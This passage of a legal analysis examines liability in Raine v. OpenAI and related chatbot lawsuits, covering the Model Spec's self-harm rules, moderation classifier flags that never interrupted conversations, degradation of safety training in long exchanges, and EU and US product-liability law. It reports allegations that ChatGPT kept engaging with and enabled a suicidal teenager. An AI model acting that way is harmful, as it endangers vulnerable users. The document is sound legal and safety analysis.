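| Date | Instructions quoted in the complaint | The family's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule to keep users engaged, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used |
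| 12 February 2025 | Take "extra care in risky situations" and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" | OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content |

The family describes the first rule more broadly than its wording supports. A teenager who writes that he feels hopeless is not asking for content that promotes self-harm, so the 2022 rule did not clearly require a refusal. The later rules were also less permissive than the table may suggest. The February 2025 version still stated that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and the family acknowledges elsewhere in the complaint that the Model Spec instructed ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. The change seems to have been that ChatGPT should keep talking to the user while refusing to help with self-harm.

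There is a serious case for that policy, since a flat "I can't answer that" may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. The family's best reply is that the instruction never to end the conversation undermined the instruction to refer the user to other people. They cite a September 2025 open letter from clinicians, which recommended that ChatGPT tell users that it is not human and cannot give the support they need, and tell them whom to call. This design differs from both the old refusal and the new open-ended conversation, and it may be the most plausible safer design in the complaint.

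The Raines also allege that Adam's use rose after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing is consistent with their theory, but it is equally consistent with Adam's condition getting worse for other reasons and him writing more because of it.

If ChatGPT did what the family alleges, it also broke the rule against enabling self-harm that OpenAI had left in place. In product law, an item that departs from its maker's own specification has a manufacturing defect, and a plaintiff who proves one does not need to propose a better design. The Raines plead only defective design and failure to warn. A court might hesitate to extend the manufacturing defect category to a model whose answers vary by nature.

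### Raine: the classifier scores

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for self-harm, violence and sexual content as Adam used ChatGPT. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50 percent confidence and 23 above 90 percent. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family says ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded Adam's age, and that the moderation system never stopped a conversation.

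According to the complaint, the system also gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm score of 0 percent, although the preceding months of conversation made its meaning clear. A classifier that examines one item at a time can miss a danger that would be obvious to someone reading the whole conversation. The Raines allege that OpenAI had the technology to assess entire conversations, and that using it would have revealed the danger.

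Much will depend on whether OpenAI's system produced and stored these scores while Adam was alive. If it did, they are evidence of what the company knew. If someone instead ran his saved messages through a moderation tool after his death, the scores show only what the company could have detected.

### OpenAI's answer and the 33 cases

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safety measures. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers,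 told PolitiFact that shifting liability in this way was disingenuous.

An earlier illness does not by itself defeat the claim, because under California law a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor in the harm. But it makes causation much harder to prove than in the defamation cases. A customer of Wolf River Electric could say that he cancelled because of what he read on Google, but Adam Raine has died and cannot say what would have changed his mind.

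OpenAI's answer also listed Section 230 as a defence. Adam wrote his own messages, but the family is suing over ChatGPT's replies, which no third party wrote. For the defence to succeed, OpenAI would probably need to make the broad argument that all of a model's output comes from its training data and the user's prompt. No ruling on this defence in *Raine* appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

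In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court grouped *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that strict product liability does not apply because ChatGPT is a service. Google makes a related argument in a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide, saying that a chatbot's outputs are unsuitable for product liability because they change (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

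### What a filter can prove

Whether a chatbot is a product affects how useful its safeguards are as evidence. In a negligence claim, OpenAI can use the more than 100 referrals to show that it took reasonable care. In a strict liability claim, care is no defence because the jury judges the product, but the referrals still matter as part of how the product behaved.

One of California's tests for a defective design weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Once a plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to show that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible. The Raines point out that ChatGPT refused to reproduce copyrighted books and would not generate an image of a public figure for Adam. These refusals show that OpenAI could make its system refuse whole categories of request. They are weaker evidence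 that a safer design was feasible for conversations about suicide, because a request for the full text of a book is easy to recognise and refusing it hurts nobody. The copyright filters were also unreliable, as GEMA's lawyers found when they asked for song lyrics.

Safeguards that a company adds after an injury can also be evidence. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the lawsuit. California does not let plaintiffs use later precautions to prove negligence, since companies might then delay making their products safer. But the state's supreme court held in a 1974 case about a truck's gearbox that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the jury may therefore hear about the new controls as evidence that the old design was defective.

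The 377 flags are most important as evidence of knowledge. OpenAI can argue that no employee read Adam Raine's messages, and a score in a database does not mean that a person knew the boy was in danger. The family can respond that somebody at OpenAI decided what would happen when a message scored above 90 percent for self-harm. If the system was set only to record the score, the people who chose that setting knew that users in danger would get no further response, even if they had never heard of Adam.

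Knowledge is easier to prove when employees have discussed a particular account. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, victims and their families alleged that public relations officials at OpenAI had overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the attacker's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this description of its decision-making, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, by contrast, the company argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

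In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck*, refused to halt a federal wrongful death case against OpenAI in favour of the state proceedings. He explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). Adam's self-harm scores would therefore do little to help someone attacked by another user prove that OpenAI knew of that risk.

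Finally, a filter can make a company's promises misleading. The Raines note that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm test that used single prompts, but 73.5 percent on a later test that used multi-turn conversations. The tests differed, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". If OpenAI knew this earlier and still advertised the perfect score, the family has a good argument that it misled users. Like the states' claims about Grok's safeguards, this claim avoids the dispute over attribution. The family would still need to identify a public statement and show when OpenAI learned that it was wrong.

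### Does this punish companies for monitoring?

OpenAI could fairly complain that the Raines are using its safety system against it, much as Stratton Oakmont used Prodigy's screening software against Prodigy. A company that scored no messages would have no record of 377 warnings for a plaintiff to find. If monitoring only creates evidence for plaintiffs, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to monitor less or delete the scores quickly.

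That advice would be poor for most of these claims. Negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, and OpenAI can hardly claim that conversations about suicide were unforeseeable. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rival of similar size that did not look for such messages would have to explain why. In a design defect claim, the missing classifier could be the defect, and Section 230(c)(2) would not excuse its absence.

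The worry is more justified for punitive damages, which California allows for conscious disregard of other people's safety but not for ordinary carelessness. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that the Raines' amended complaint changed the accusation against OpenAI from "reckless indifference" to "intentional misconduct". A company that has logged hundreds of warnings is more exposed to that accusation than one that never looked for any, although the latter may have been more dangerous.

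Courts can limit this effect by asking what a reasonable company would have done with the flag. Having employees read every conversation has obvious drawbacks. At ten minutes each, a million conversations a week would require about 4,200 full-time reviewers. A company of OpenAI's size might manage that, but strangers would be reading the most private things people write, a concern the suicide prevention expert Shelby Rowe raised in eWeek's report. An automatic response to repeated high scores, such as replacing the open-ended conversation with a short message and a crisis number, would need no reviewers and expose nobody's messages. A company that considered such a step and rejected it for good clinical reasons should be in a better position than one that never decided what its flags were for.

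### Statutes that treat software as a product

The European Union has largely settled the argument over whether software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI systems, and treats an AI system's provider as a manufacturer. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

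The directive covers death, physical injury, and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and loss of data, except data used even partly for professional purposes. It does not cover harm to reputation, purely financial losses, or violations of privacy as such, and only natural persons can claim. The Munich publishers could not have used it against Google, nor could Campact have used it against xAI. A family in the Raines' position could use it, though they might face a European version of Conway's distinction. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so a provider could argue that a harmful answer is information and not a fault in the software.

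The rules on evidence give companies little reason to avoid monitoring. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the company fails to comply. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law excludes that defence. The test is objective, so a company cannot use the defence merely because it never examined its own chats. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, which could matter if an update weakens a refusal rule. A better filter released later does not by itself prove that the older version was defective.

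U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Individuals, states and the federal government could sue. If the bill were enacted, OpenAI could no longer defeat such a claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

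The bill's definition of harm, as introduced, is much wider than the European one because it includes financial and reputational injury and emotional distress. Robby Starbuck could therefore try to reframe his complaint against Google as a claim that the lack of a filter for invented crimes is a design defect. The actual malice rule would probably still apply. In 1988 the Supreme Court applied that rule to a public figure who had sued *Hustler* for emotional distress over a parody, and a court would have the same reason to apply it to a product claim based on a false statement.
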